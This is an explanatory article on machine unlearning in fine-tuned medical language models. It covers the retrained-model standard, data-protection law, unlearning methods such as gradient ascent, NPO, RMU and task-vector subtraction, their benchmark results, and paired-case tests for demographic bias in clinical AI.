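# Unlearning medical biases and specific knowledge from fine-tuned language models

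## What unlearning is and what a medical language model may need to unlearn

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material, without retraining it from the start. Computer scientists have studied it since the mid-2010s, first in simpler statistical models and more recently in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In medicine, the material may be one patient's record, knowledge of a disease, an outdated treatment rule, or a learned tendency to treat one group of patients differently from another.

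Medical language models summarise notes, suggest diagnosis codes and answer clinicians' questions. Developers usually make one by taking a general-purpose model, called the base model, and training it further on a smaller collection of medical text, a step known as fine-tuning. If part of that collection turns out to be wrong or unfair, or the hospital loses the right to use it, the hospital can easily delete the text. Removing its effect on the model is much harder, and it is often unclear whether a given method has removed the information or only made it harder to reach.

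### What a model stores

A language model is a mathematical function that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its output depends on a long list of numbers, the weights, of which even a modest current model has billions. Training sets those numbers. The computer feeds in a text, measures how badly the model predicted each token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. For a text x made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the usual measure of error is

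L(θ; x) = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

where θ stands for all the weights together and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L. Here ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small number that fixes the size of the step.

A patient's note therefore has no single location in the model. Training on it changes very many weights by tiny amounts, and each of those weights also carries the effect of thousands of other notes. An engineer cannot simply subtract the note's share afterwards, because each training step depends on the ones before it. The step for the 500th note starts from the weights produced by the first 499, so leaving out one early note would slightly change every later step.

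The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU countries, gives a compatible account in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It states that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (another word for weights). The stored form differs from the original text, but someone may still be able to extract the original information.

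Deleting a record from the hospital's database does not change the weights of a model already trained on it, because the finished model does not consult the database again. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) start from this point in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*. They add that removing names and other identifiers from the records does not help either, since this changes only the raw records and not what a model has already learned from them. The exception is a system that looks up patient documents in a separate store each time it answers. In that case, deleting the document removes most of the information, although logs, prompt histories and any fine-tuning data may still hold copies.

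In *AMNESIA*, a benchmark for medical unlearning, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much a model can learn from fine-tuning on clinical notes. They trained Llama 3-8B, an openly available base model with about eight billion weights, first on 8,820 de-identified patient notes and then on 52,920 questions and answers about the same patients. They kept back two further questions per patient. On a combined score of answer quality from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned model reached about 1.0 on factual questions from its training and about 0.95 on those that required clinical reasoning. On the questions they had kept back, it reached about 0.6 for factual questions and 0.2 for reasoning questions. The model had learned the trained answers almost perfectly, and it could state some of the facts in the notes when a new question asked for them. Part of the 0.6 may reflect general medical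 knowledge and familiar phrasing, since the score rewards wording close to the reference answer.

### The retrained model as the standard

Most work on unlearning uses the same three definitions, which *REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026) states for clinical notes. In its benchmark, a model is trained on 30,257 intensive-care records to predict which of ten common disease categories apply to each admission. The full training set is D. The forget set, D_f, contains the examples whose influence should be removed. The retain set, D_r, contains the rest, and the model should perform as well on it as before. If A is the training procedure, then A(D) is the original model and A(D_r) is the retrained model, which the same training would have produced without the forget set. An unlearning method is meant to turn A(D) into a model that behaves like A(D_r).

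The comparison uses behaviour rather than weights because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Two retrainings on the same data give different weights, so there is no single correct set of weights to check an unlearned model against.

The retrained model can still guess correctly about a patient whose notes it never saw. If a patient with type 2 diabetes took metformin, the model will still guess metformin, because so many other patients take it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) contain nearly the same test for legal use, comparing a data product made from a set of records with a second version made without the records of one man, John Smith. A conclusion about him that follows equally well from both versions comes from the population at large, while one that follows only from the version with his records relates to him. Unlearning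 a patient means removing this second kind of information.

Sharma and colleagues also require that, after perfect unlearning, the model's errors on the forget set look just like its errors on records it never saw. They check this with membership inference, a test of whether a given record was in the training data. An attacker whose accuracy is 0.5, no better than a coin toss, has found no trace of the forget set, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

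Exact unlearning repeats the affected training without the forget set, while approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, usually with a small fraction of the computation. Porter and colleagues estimate that exact unlearning of a large model takes days or weeks of computation, while approximate unlearning often takes hours. They treat exact retraining as the benchmark for all other methods.

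Suppression stops a model from stating information that its weights still hold, while removal leaves the weights without that information in any recoverable form. A filter that blocks a patient's name from the output only suppresses it. Exact unlearning removes information by construction, provided the forget set is complete. Approximate unlearning may do either, and a refusal to answer doesn't show which. Any information targeted for unlearning that someone can still obtain from the model is residual leakage. The difference between suppression and removal matters most when outsiders can get the weights, because they can then study the model's internals or train it further, and further training can restore suppressed information.

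### Four requests to one hospital

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned an openly available base model on 40,000 of its own discharge notes. Clinicians use the model to summarise admissions, suggest diagnosis codes and answer questions about treatment. Over a year, the hospital receives four requests to change the model.

| Request | What the hospital can list | Where the model probably learned it | What success would mean |
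|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one patient's record | The patient's notes and anything made from them | Fine-tuning | The model knows no more about the patient than one that never saw the notes |
| Stop predicting one disease category | Every note that carries the diagnosis code | Fine-tuning for the code, the base model for the disease | The code no longer appears, and other diagnoses are as accurate as before |
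| Drop an outdated treatment rule | The rule itself, and documents that state or follow it | Both | The model gives the current rule |
| Stop treating two groups of patients differently | No particular record | Both | The same case gets the same answer for either group |

The patient's record is the simplest to specify, but the text to unlearn can include more than the record itself. A referral letter may repeat the patient's history, a relative's note may mention it, and the developers may have generated practice questions from it.

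In the disease category, the hospital might find that its labels for acute kidney failure are unreliable. A database query can return every note with that label, but hospital patients tend to have several conditions at once, so the model also learns about heart failure and diabetes from the same notes. Sharma and colleagues identify this overlap as a particular difficulty of clinical data. Making the model unlearn one label can disrupt links it has learned between diseases, even where those links still hold for the patients it should handle.

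The treatment rule can be stated in one sentence, and the hospital can search for the guideline documents that contain it. The search will miss some of the text that taught the model the rule, because many notes reflect it only in what the doctor prescribed. The pharmacists also want the model to replace the old rule with the current one, since a model that gives no advice about the treatment is little better than one that gives last decade's advice.

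The fourth request is of a different kind. Say an audit finds that the model recommends a cardiology referral less often for women than for men with the same chest pain. The auditors used a paired-case test, which presents the same clinical case twice and changes only the patient's demographic details. For a case c, write r(c, woman) and r(c, man) for the probability that the model recommends referral. The bias is then the average, over many cases, of

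r(c, man) − r(c, woman)

This number describes the model's answers as a whole. Any one answer might be defensible, and no single training note corresponds to the gap between them. Deleting one note would barely change the average. Deleting all the notes about women would make the model worse, because it would then know less about women. Porter and colleagues similarly warn that a dermatology system that unlearns melanoma cases from one group could then perform poorly on patients with similar skin.

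So the usual standard has no clear meaning for a bias. A hospital could in principle build A(D_r) for a patient's record, but a bias has no agreed D_r. Researchers must either choose a stand-in for the forget set or drop the comparison and set a target directly, such as equal answers on paired cases. Sometimes an audit traces a bias to its source. Porter and colleagues mention a model that picks up a harmful shortcut from the way one site codes its patients. In such a case, the site's records, or the one misleading feature in them, can serve as a forget set. Porter and colleagues call removing a whole patient, site or cohort "record-level unlearning", and removing one feature or annotation "attribute- or feature-level unlearning". For biased features, they would first consider correcting or masking the data, or retraining on a corrected set.

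### What came with the base model

Repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set can undo only what the original fine-tuning did. The hospital started from base weights θ₀, which another organisation had already trained on a very large amount of general text, and everything in θ₀ survives if the hospital fine-tunes from it again. Porter and colleagues make the same point about fine-tuned models in general. This limit clearly separates the four requests into those that repeating the fine-tuning can meet and those it can't.

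The hospital's private notes were presumably never in the base model's training data, so fine-tuning the base model again without the patient's record should remove that information. This is less certain for patients who appear in published case reports, which may well have been in the training data. The outdated rule, however, was standard advice for years and appears in textbooks and on many web pages. A hospital could delete every note that follows the rule, fine-tune again, and still get the same bad advice from what the base model had already learned. The same is true of a bias that general text already contains.

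The division also affects the usual argument for approximate unlearning, which is that retraining is expensive. For a fine-tuned model, the affected training is only the fine-tuning run, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation that produced the base model. A hospital that gets two withdrawals a year can probably use exact unlearning. One that gets two a week may not be able to, particularly since it must check the model's clinical performance after each run. For base-model knowledge, the hospital can use only approximate methods, because it has neither the original training data nor the computing power to retrain. It also has no retrained model against which to check the result. If a vendor hosts the model and keeps the weights, the hospital cannot use even approximate methods, and Porter and colleagues suggest that it ask for evidence of deletion as a condition of purchase.

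### Why a hospital would ask

Porter and colleagues, a group of Australian clinicians and machine-learning researchers, give the fullest list of reasons for unlearning. Their article is a policy argument and reports no experiment. They say high-risk clinical AI should be designed from the start so that someone can later remove or correct the influence of particular data.

A medical language model may need to unlearn patients' data when they withdraw from a registry or biobank, which is routine in long-running programmes. An Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander community may also withdraw approval for data that it governs collectively, and the duty to unlearn it may then come from a research agreement or ethics approval rather than privacy law. Licences for outside datasets expire. Someone may discover that an attacker planted false readings, or that a sepsis model learned from wrong outcome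 labels. Medical knowledge also changes. The classification of heart failure has changed over the past decade, so a model trained on old labels may apply definitions that cardiologists have abandoned.

The article recommends unlearning for only some of these cases. Wrong labels should first be corrected, although a model that has already learned from them may also need retraining or unlearning. Small models should be retrained in full. If a patient has withdrawn consent, Porter and colleagues think approximate unlearning may not be good enough. The remaining options are to do exact retraining, use a method with a formal mathematical guarantee (so far available mainly for simpler models), or retire the model.

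They also set out a procedure in which the hospital logs the request, checks that the person has authority to make it, and then works out which models and services the data reached. It decides whether to restrict or suspend those services in the meantime. A committee sets in advance how much loss of performance is tolerable, and engineers carry out the unlearning. The hospital then tests the result against those limits and, if it fails, returns to the old version or escalates. The procedure depends on records of which data went into which model, which most health systems lack.

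Testing is the weak point. Porter and colleagues concede that there is no agreed test set for unlearning, and they propose checks on accuracy, calibration and patient subgroups, with membership inference "where feasible". Nearly all of these measure utility, or whether the model still does its job. Only membership inference tests for traces of the data that should have been removed. They also describe healthcare-specific benchmarks as undeveloped, which was slightly out of date on publication in July 2026 because *AMNESIA* and *REMEDI* had appeared in the previous two months. Practical experience is also limited. The clearest deployed examples they cite are image generators that have had certain artistic styles removed, along with research on medical imaging.

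### What the law requires of the model

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent. The EDPB (2026) states in draft guidelines on scientific research that the data must then be erased unless another legal basis justifies keeping them. Researchers may refuse an erasure request only if granting it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. That is hard to show when one person among many thousands asks for erasure, so our invented hospital would probably have to delete the patient's notes.

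Porter and colleagues stress that a duty to delete source records does not settle whether the model must also change, and that no court has yet tested whether Article 17 applies to a model's parameters. By their account, the opt-out in Article 71 of the European Health Data Space, the EU's regulation on sharing health data, covers only future secondary use of a patient's data and does not require removal from existing models. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of tracing one person's contribution after training. They also report that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office considers that individual rights may apply where a model itself contains personal data.

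Much therefore depends on whether a given model contains personal data. The EDPB rejected a general answer in its 2024 opinion and asked authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about anyone in the training set, or obtain it through ordinary queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model. This standard is hard to meet through suppression, because someone with the weights may still be able to extract data that the model refuses to give in a chat. A model built to supply personal data about the people in its training set cannot be anonymous. The hospital's model has a different purpose, so the hospital could argue that it is anonymous, but would need evidence.

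The authorities' most recent statement on unlearning itself is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft dated 7 July 2026 that was open for comment until 30 October. It covers data that private organisations collect from the internet and expressly excludes an organisation's own data, so it would not govern a model that a hospital had fine-tuned on its own notes. It still shows how regulators see the technology. The EDPB considers that personal data currently "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. If sensitive data such as health information appear in a system's output, it says the developer should block them immediately, for example with stronger output filters, and consider unlearning in the longer term. If unlearning algorithms can one day guarantee deletion, they may become an alternative to filters or retraining. The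 EDPB does not say what evidence would establish such a guarantee, and Porter and colleagues ask regulators to define adequate erasure from a model.

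## How unlearning methods change a model

Most unlearning methods train the model a little further, using a loss designed to undo part of its earlier training. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common form as

minimise F(θ; D_f) + λ R(θ; D_r)

The forget loss F falls as the model's behaviour on the forget set moves away from the original. The retain loss R rises as the model does worse on the retain set, and the number λ sets the balance between the two. The methods differ mainly in F. Some lower the probability of the original answers, some scramble the model's internal activations, and some train the model to refuse. Weight subtraction does not use this kind of loss.

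Researchers developed most of these methods for language models in 2024 and tested them on invented biographies, news articles, novels and hazardous knowledge. Methods designed for medical text came later. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) collects the main methods in one software framework so that others can run them under the same conditions.

### Gradient ascent, and why it wrecks the model

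Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step, so that the loss on the forget set rises:

θ ← θ + η∇L(D_f)

Gradient ascent maximises the loss on the forget set, L(D_f), which is the same as minimising −L(D_f). Training added the information by lowering this loss, so raising it might remove the information. However, the ascent steps do not retrace the original training path, since they start from the finished weights.

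The larger problem is that −L(D_f) has no lower bound. For an answer with probability p, it equals log p, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. Making the answer a hundred times less likely always lowers the loss by about 4.6, whether p goes from 1 to 0.01 or from one in ten billion to one in a trillion, so training keeps pushing p down even after the model has effectively stopped giving the answer.

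The steps in gradient ascent do not shrink as training continues. A model scores each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. Ordinary training raises p towards 1, which shrinks the steps, while gradient ascent lowers p towards 0, so the gradient grows towards its maximum and stays there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, for a simple logistic classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps.

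The damage spreads because the model uses the same weights to predict the forgotten text and everything else. For example, to predict the sentence "Mrs A received apixaban for atrial fibrillation", the model uses what it has learned about Mrs A, the drug, the disease and English grammar. Making the sentence less likely can weaken any of this knowledge, and the loss has no term to protect it.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case, in which unlearning stopped a model from producing toxic text by destroying its ability to write. Gradient ascent on toxic comments cut the share of toxic outputs from GPT-2 Large, an early language model, from 4.8% to zero. It also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, from 16.4 to more than ten billion.

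Much of the later evidence comes from *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors do not exist, the base model cannot already know them, and a retrained model is cheap to make. The benchmark has two main scores:

- **Forget quality** compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, it takes the probability of wrong answers relative to the right one, then tests whether these ratios are distributed alike in both models. The score is the test's p-value. Above 0.05, the test cannot tell the models apart.
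- **Model utility** combines nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts into a number from 0 to 1.

When Zhang and colleagues unlearned 1% of the authors by gradient ascent, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped sharply. Stopping in time would have helped, but they found no pattern an engineer could use to decide when to stop.

### Adding a retain term

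Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

−L(D_f) + L(D_r)

Each step now pushes the model away from the forget set and back towards good answers on the rest. This works better than gradient ascent alone, but the first term is still unbounded, and the second directly protects only the material that engineers put in it. When *TOFU* used the method to unlearn 5% of the authors, answers got worse on all the test sets, and faster on questions closer to the forgotten material. In a hospital, the closest material would usually be the notes of other patients with the same disease.

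KL minimisation keeps the same forget term but replaces the retain term with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At each position in a retained text, it is

Σ p₀(t) log [p₀(t) / p(t)]

summed over all possible next tokens t, where p₀ is the original model's probability and p the current one. Gradient difference rewards the model for predicting the token that actually came next. KL minimisation instead holds the whole spread of predictions in place, including the original model's mistakes.

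The KL retain term takes effect only after the model has begun to change. Before the first step, the model is identical to the original, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero, and the first step is plain gradient ascent. After two passes through the forget set, a model unlearned in this way answered a question about a fictional author's plans with a phrase that ended "running running running". *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) also reports that KL minimisation still damages retained material. *TOFU* describes the methods it tested as weak baselines.

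### Negative preference optimisation: a worked example

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in April 2024, changes the forget term so that its effect weakens as the model becomes less likely to give the answer. They adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget example as a rejected answer and uses no preferred answer.

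Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and let b be a setting that the engineer chooses. The loss for one example is

(2/b) log(1 + r^b)

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^b / (r^b + 1)

At the start r = 1, so W = 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. After that, W depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen.

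| Current probability relative to the original (r) | Weight in gradient ascent | W in NPO, b = 1 | W in NPO, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

With b = 1, once an answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, NPO pushes it down only 2% as hard as gradient ascent would. The loss has already dropped from 1.39 to 0.02 and can't go below zero, so making the answer another hundred times less likely would barely reduce it. With b = 0.1, NPO still pushes 77% as hard at the same point. As b approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

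The larger b can make unlearning nearly stop too early, even though it looks safer. The value r refers to the whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token in a 50-token answer becomes 9% less likely, r drops to about 0.01. With b = 1, the method would then nearly stop, although the model could still produce the answer. This is probably why engineers usually choose small values of b. Dorna and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

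In the logistic setting where gradient ascent makes a model drift in proportion to the number of steps, Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO makes it drift only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Their experiments on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model were consistent with this. When they unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors, only versions of NPO reached a forget quality above 0.05. When they unlearned 10%, only NPO with a retain term exceeded 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility.

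Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 unexpectedly improved forget quality as well as utility, though raising it further to 5 reduced forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The resulting model resembles a retrained model, which answers fluently but gets the details wrong.

### SimNPO and the problem of the starting point

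NPO compares each answer's probability with its probability before unlearning. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) identified two problems with this in *Simplicity Prevails*. First, every example starts with a weight of W = 1, so NPO behaves much like gradient ascent in the early steps, when utility drops most. Second, it misallocates effort, because an answer the model barely knew gets the same initial push as one it had memorised. NPO was also worse at forgetting short answers, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 on the longer half.

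Their simplified version, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model. For an answer of n tokens with probability p, let g = p^(1/n), which is the typical probability of one token. In its usual setting, the loss is

(2/b) log(1 + g^b)

and each example's weight is

(1/n) × 2g^b / (g^b + 1)

The formula has the same shape as NPO's, but g measures how likely the answer still is, while r measures how far that likelihood has fallen. With b = 4.5, one of the values Dorna and colleagues used, the part of the weight that depends on g is 0.77 when a typical token has probability 0.9, and 0.08 when it has probability 0.5. So a fact the model hardly knew gets a small push from the beginning. Dividing by n gives short answers more weight.

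When Fan and colleagues unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO reached 0.79. The two methods had almost equal utility, at 0.58 and 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the retrained model. Gradient ascent reduced utility to zero. Gradient difference kept it at 0.56, but its forget quality was below one in a hundred million, so its answers were still easy to distinguish from the retrained model's.

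Because SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model, nothing in its forget term limits how far the model moves from the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models unlearned with SimNPO often drift away and lose much of their utility, even with a retain term.

### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, its activations. The next layer takes these as input. RMU picks one layer and trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text move towards a meaningless target:

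‖a(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖a(x_r) − a₀(x_r)‖²

Here a stands for the current activations at that layer and a₀ for the original model's, while x_f and x_r are texts from the forget and retain sets. The vector u is a fixed random vector, c sets its size, and α is the weight of the retain term. The forget term reaches its minimum of zero when the activations match the target, so it has a stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. The later layers then receive numbers unrelated to the text, and the model often gives incoherent answers on the forgotten subject.

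*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the first version of the paper, the method was called CUT and used a direction computed from the difference between the model's activations for "novice" and "expert" instead of a random vector. CUT reduced one seven-billion-weight model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

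The retain set in those experiments was general encyclopaedia text. The researchers had also collected retain texts on biology and computing, but found that the method worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, since training on similar text could restore the unwanted knowledge. This is a drawback for a hospital, because if the forget set is notes on kidney failure and the retain set is general text, no term in the loss directly protects what the model has learned about heart failure.

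*The WMDP Benchmark* also found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was sufficient. The weights of the other layers don't change, so those layers keep any information they held about the forget set. RMU can therefore stop a model from using information without removing all of it.

### Training the model to say "I don't know"

Refusal training pairs each question in the forget set with a refusal and trains on these pairs together with the retain set:

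L(D_idk) + L(D_r)

*TOFU* used about a hundred wordings of the refusal. Both terms in the objective are ordinary training losses with a minimum, so the method is more stable than gradient ascent. A variant uses DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the original answer as the rejected one.

In the basic version, the loss does not include the original answer. That answer becomes less likely only because the refusal takes its place, and nothing requires the knowledge to be removed from the weights. On a forgetting scale where the original model gets 0, Dorna and colleagues measured 0.08 for the basic version and 0.31 for the retrained model, so the basic version works almost entirely by suppressing the answer.

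Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to refuse, including those trained with DPO, also tended to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions. Even a well-targeted refusal differs from the plausible guess a retrained model would make. If a model guesses about most patients but refuses to answer about one, the refusal suggests that this patient's record was once in the training data.

AltPO, a related method in the OpenUnlearning framework, trains the model to give plausible alternative answers that it generates itself. This avoids conspicuous refusals, but in a medical setting it would train the model to state invented details about a real person.

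### Subtracting a weight change

Ilharco and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2022. First they fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted material. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's, which they call a task vector, is

τ = θ_unwanted − θ₀

They then move the original model the opposite way:

θ_new = θ₀ − λτ

λ sets how much of the change to subtract, and is chosen by testing the result on separate data. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, researchers first trained a copy on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting that change from the original model cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random change of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. The method needs examples of an unwanted behaviour but not the records that caused it, so it is a candidate for removing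 biases.

Subtraction has done much worse at removing particular texts. In a 2024 paper, Fan and colleagues tested it on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books. Subtraction increased the model's word-for-word reproduction of the news articles from a score of 58.3 to 77.4, while a model retrained without them scored 20.8. On the books, the score stayed at about 99.

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) suggests one possible reason. It proves, for simplified classification tasks, that subtraction can remove a task that is irrelevant to the others or contradicts them. Medical records rarely meet that condition, since notes on diabetes have much in common with notes on kidney disease.

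The effect also depends on how much is subtracted. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured this in image models, using weight changes transferred from one model to another. When the changes were scaled by λ = 0.5 before subtraction, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two other tasks. At λ = 1, the drops were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. At higher values of λ, performance on all three tasks fell together.

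### Which weights to update

Engineers can apply any of these losses to the whole model or only to part of it. For their medical benchmark, Davoudi and colleagues updated only layer 7 when they used gradient difference, KL minimisation and SimNPO. They did this to limit changes in the model's behaviour on retained patients and to save computation.

A more ambitious reason would be that particular layers hold the unwanted knowledge, so changing them removes it cleanly. The evidence for this is mixed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which updating randomly chosen parts of a model worked as well as updating the parts that supposedly held the knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that researchers normally have no independent record of where a fact is stored. Using the same technique to find and check the location therefore tests only whether the technique gives consistent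 results.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports the opposite for models that handle images and text. NPO made these models forget people's identities more thoroughly, and did less damage, when it updated only certain feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The researchers chose these layers by tracing which ones most affected the answer. Updating random layers caused forgetting only by ruining performance on retained material. But tracing alone was not a reliable guide, because it also pointed strongly to the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, and updating those barely reduced the model's knowledge.

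Updating the whole model does not guarantee a deep change either. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning and found that they stayed almost the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the output. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly changed how the model produced its answer and left most of the encoded knowledge intact.

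Another option is to train a small adapter. In the common form, called LoRA, the engineer freezes a weight matrix M and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses M + BA in place of M. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in M. This saves memory and restricts the kinds of change training can make.

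Training only adapters does not stop a bad loss from damaging the model. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) trained adapters with gradient difference on TOFU, and the models still lost much of their utility. Initializing the adapters from the weights that mattered most for the forget set did not solve this, although it helped with a different forget loss.

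Unlearning with an adapter also leaves the original weights in place. Anyone who has the files can detach the adapter and recover the old model, including what it learned from the patient's record. To prevent this, a hospital would at least have to merge the adapter into the weights and delete the earlier version. If the hospital used an adapter for the original fine-tuning, however, the notes never affected the base weights. It can then discard that adapter and train a new one without the patient's record, a form of exact unlearning that takes relatively little compute.

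### How the methods compare now

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, using a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and allowing each method 27 tuning trials. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on forgetting, utility and privacy. Forgetting measures how little the model still knows of the forget set, and utility measures how well it does everything else. Privacy measures how closely its responses to four membership inference attacks match the retrained model's. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one very low score pulls it down.

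| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Refusal training with DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
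| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

UNDIAL lowers the original model's score for each correct token by a set amount and trains the model to match the adjusted predictions.

SimNPO ranks first overall and gradient difference last. Without the privacy score, gradient difference ranks first and SimNPO sixth. The rankings reverse because SimNPO's forgetting score of 0.32 nearly matches the retrained model's 0.31, while gradient difference scores 0.97. The retrained model never saw the authors, but its score is low because it can still guess some of the wording. Gradient difference makes the right answers far less likely than they would be if the model had never seen them. This is no better for privacy, because a suspiciously unlikely answer also shows that the model was once trained on the record.

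The tuning probably affected these results. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using only its forgetting and utility scores, reasoning that engineers in practice would not have a retrained model to measure privacy against. This favours settings that forget too much, which may partly explain why NPO scored only 0.06 on privacy here, when Fan and colleagues had found it hard to distinguish from a retrained model. SimNPO's perfect utility score is also hard to reconcile with the heavy losses reported in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Results from one benchmark and one small model are not enough to establish how a method will behave on clinical notes.

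The published version of *OpenUnlearning* covers 13 methods, and researchers on medical unlearning have started to use it. Davoudi and colleagues took RMU, gradient difference, KL minimisation and SimNPO from the framework as top-performing methods, although gradient difference came last in the overall ranking of eight methods and KL minimisation was not ranked. The relevant ranking depends on the request. A hospital that must delete a patient's record needs the model to resemble one that never saw it, so the privacy score is essential. The ranking without privacy is more relevant for an outdated treatment rule, because nobody is trying to hide that the model once learned it. Neither ranking measures whether the model gives the current rule instead.

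## How bias in medical language models is measured

An engineer who wants to remove a bias has no retrained model to aim for, so they have to set the target by measuring the model's answers, most often with a paired-case test.

### The paired-case test, step by step

The tester starts with a set of clinical cases and a decision, such as whether to order a scan, and drops every case in which the patient's sex or ethnicity should affect the answer. Each remaining case has two versions that differ only in the patient's sex or ethnicity. The model answers each version separately, under the same settings, and the tester compares the two answers in each pair.

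Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five models for gender bias in emergency triage. They built 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions from a Boston hospital's records and asked the models to give each patient an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The two descriptions in a pair had the same complaint, age, vital signs and medicines, but a different stated gender and invented first name.

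The way a case signals gender can affect the result. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as the less urgent one more often than the male version, even when only the stated gender changed. Gemini 3 Flash did so only when the name changed too. A later study of pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), used two names for each group. With only one name per group, a tester cannot tell whether a model is reacting to the group or to that name.

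### Bias and prevalence

Some differences between groups are medically real. In *Women do not have heart attacks!*, Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 2,048 French clinical cases and used them to write 21,000 fictional cases about ten disorders. A third of the prompts did not specify the patient's gender. The table compares the results for those prompts with estimates for real patients.

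| Disorder | Men per woman, real patients | Men per woman, generated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | Men only | 8 |
| Heart attack | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Sickle-cell anaemia | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Colon cancer | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Depression | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The ratios for prostate cancer and heart attack are almost equal, but only the prostate cancer ratio has an anatomical explanation, since most people with a prostate are men. Heart attacks are moderately more common in men, and the models exaggerated the difference about fivefold. The cases used for fine-tuning were 51% male, so the skew probably came from the base models.

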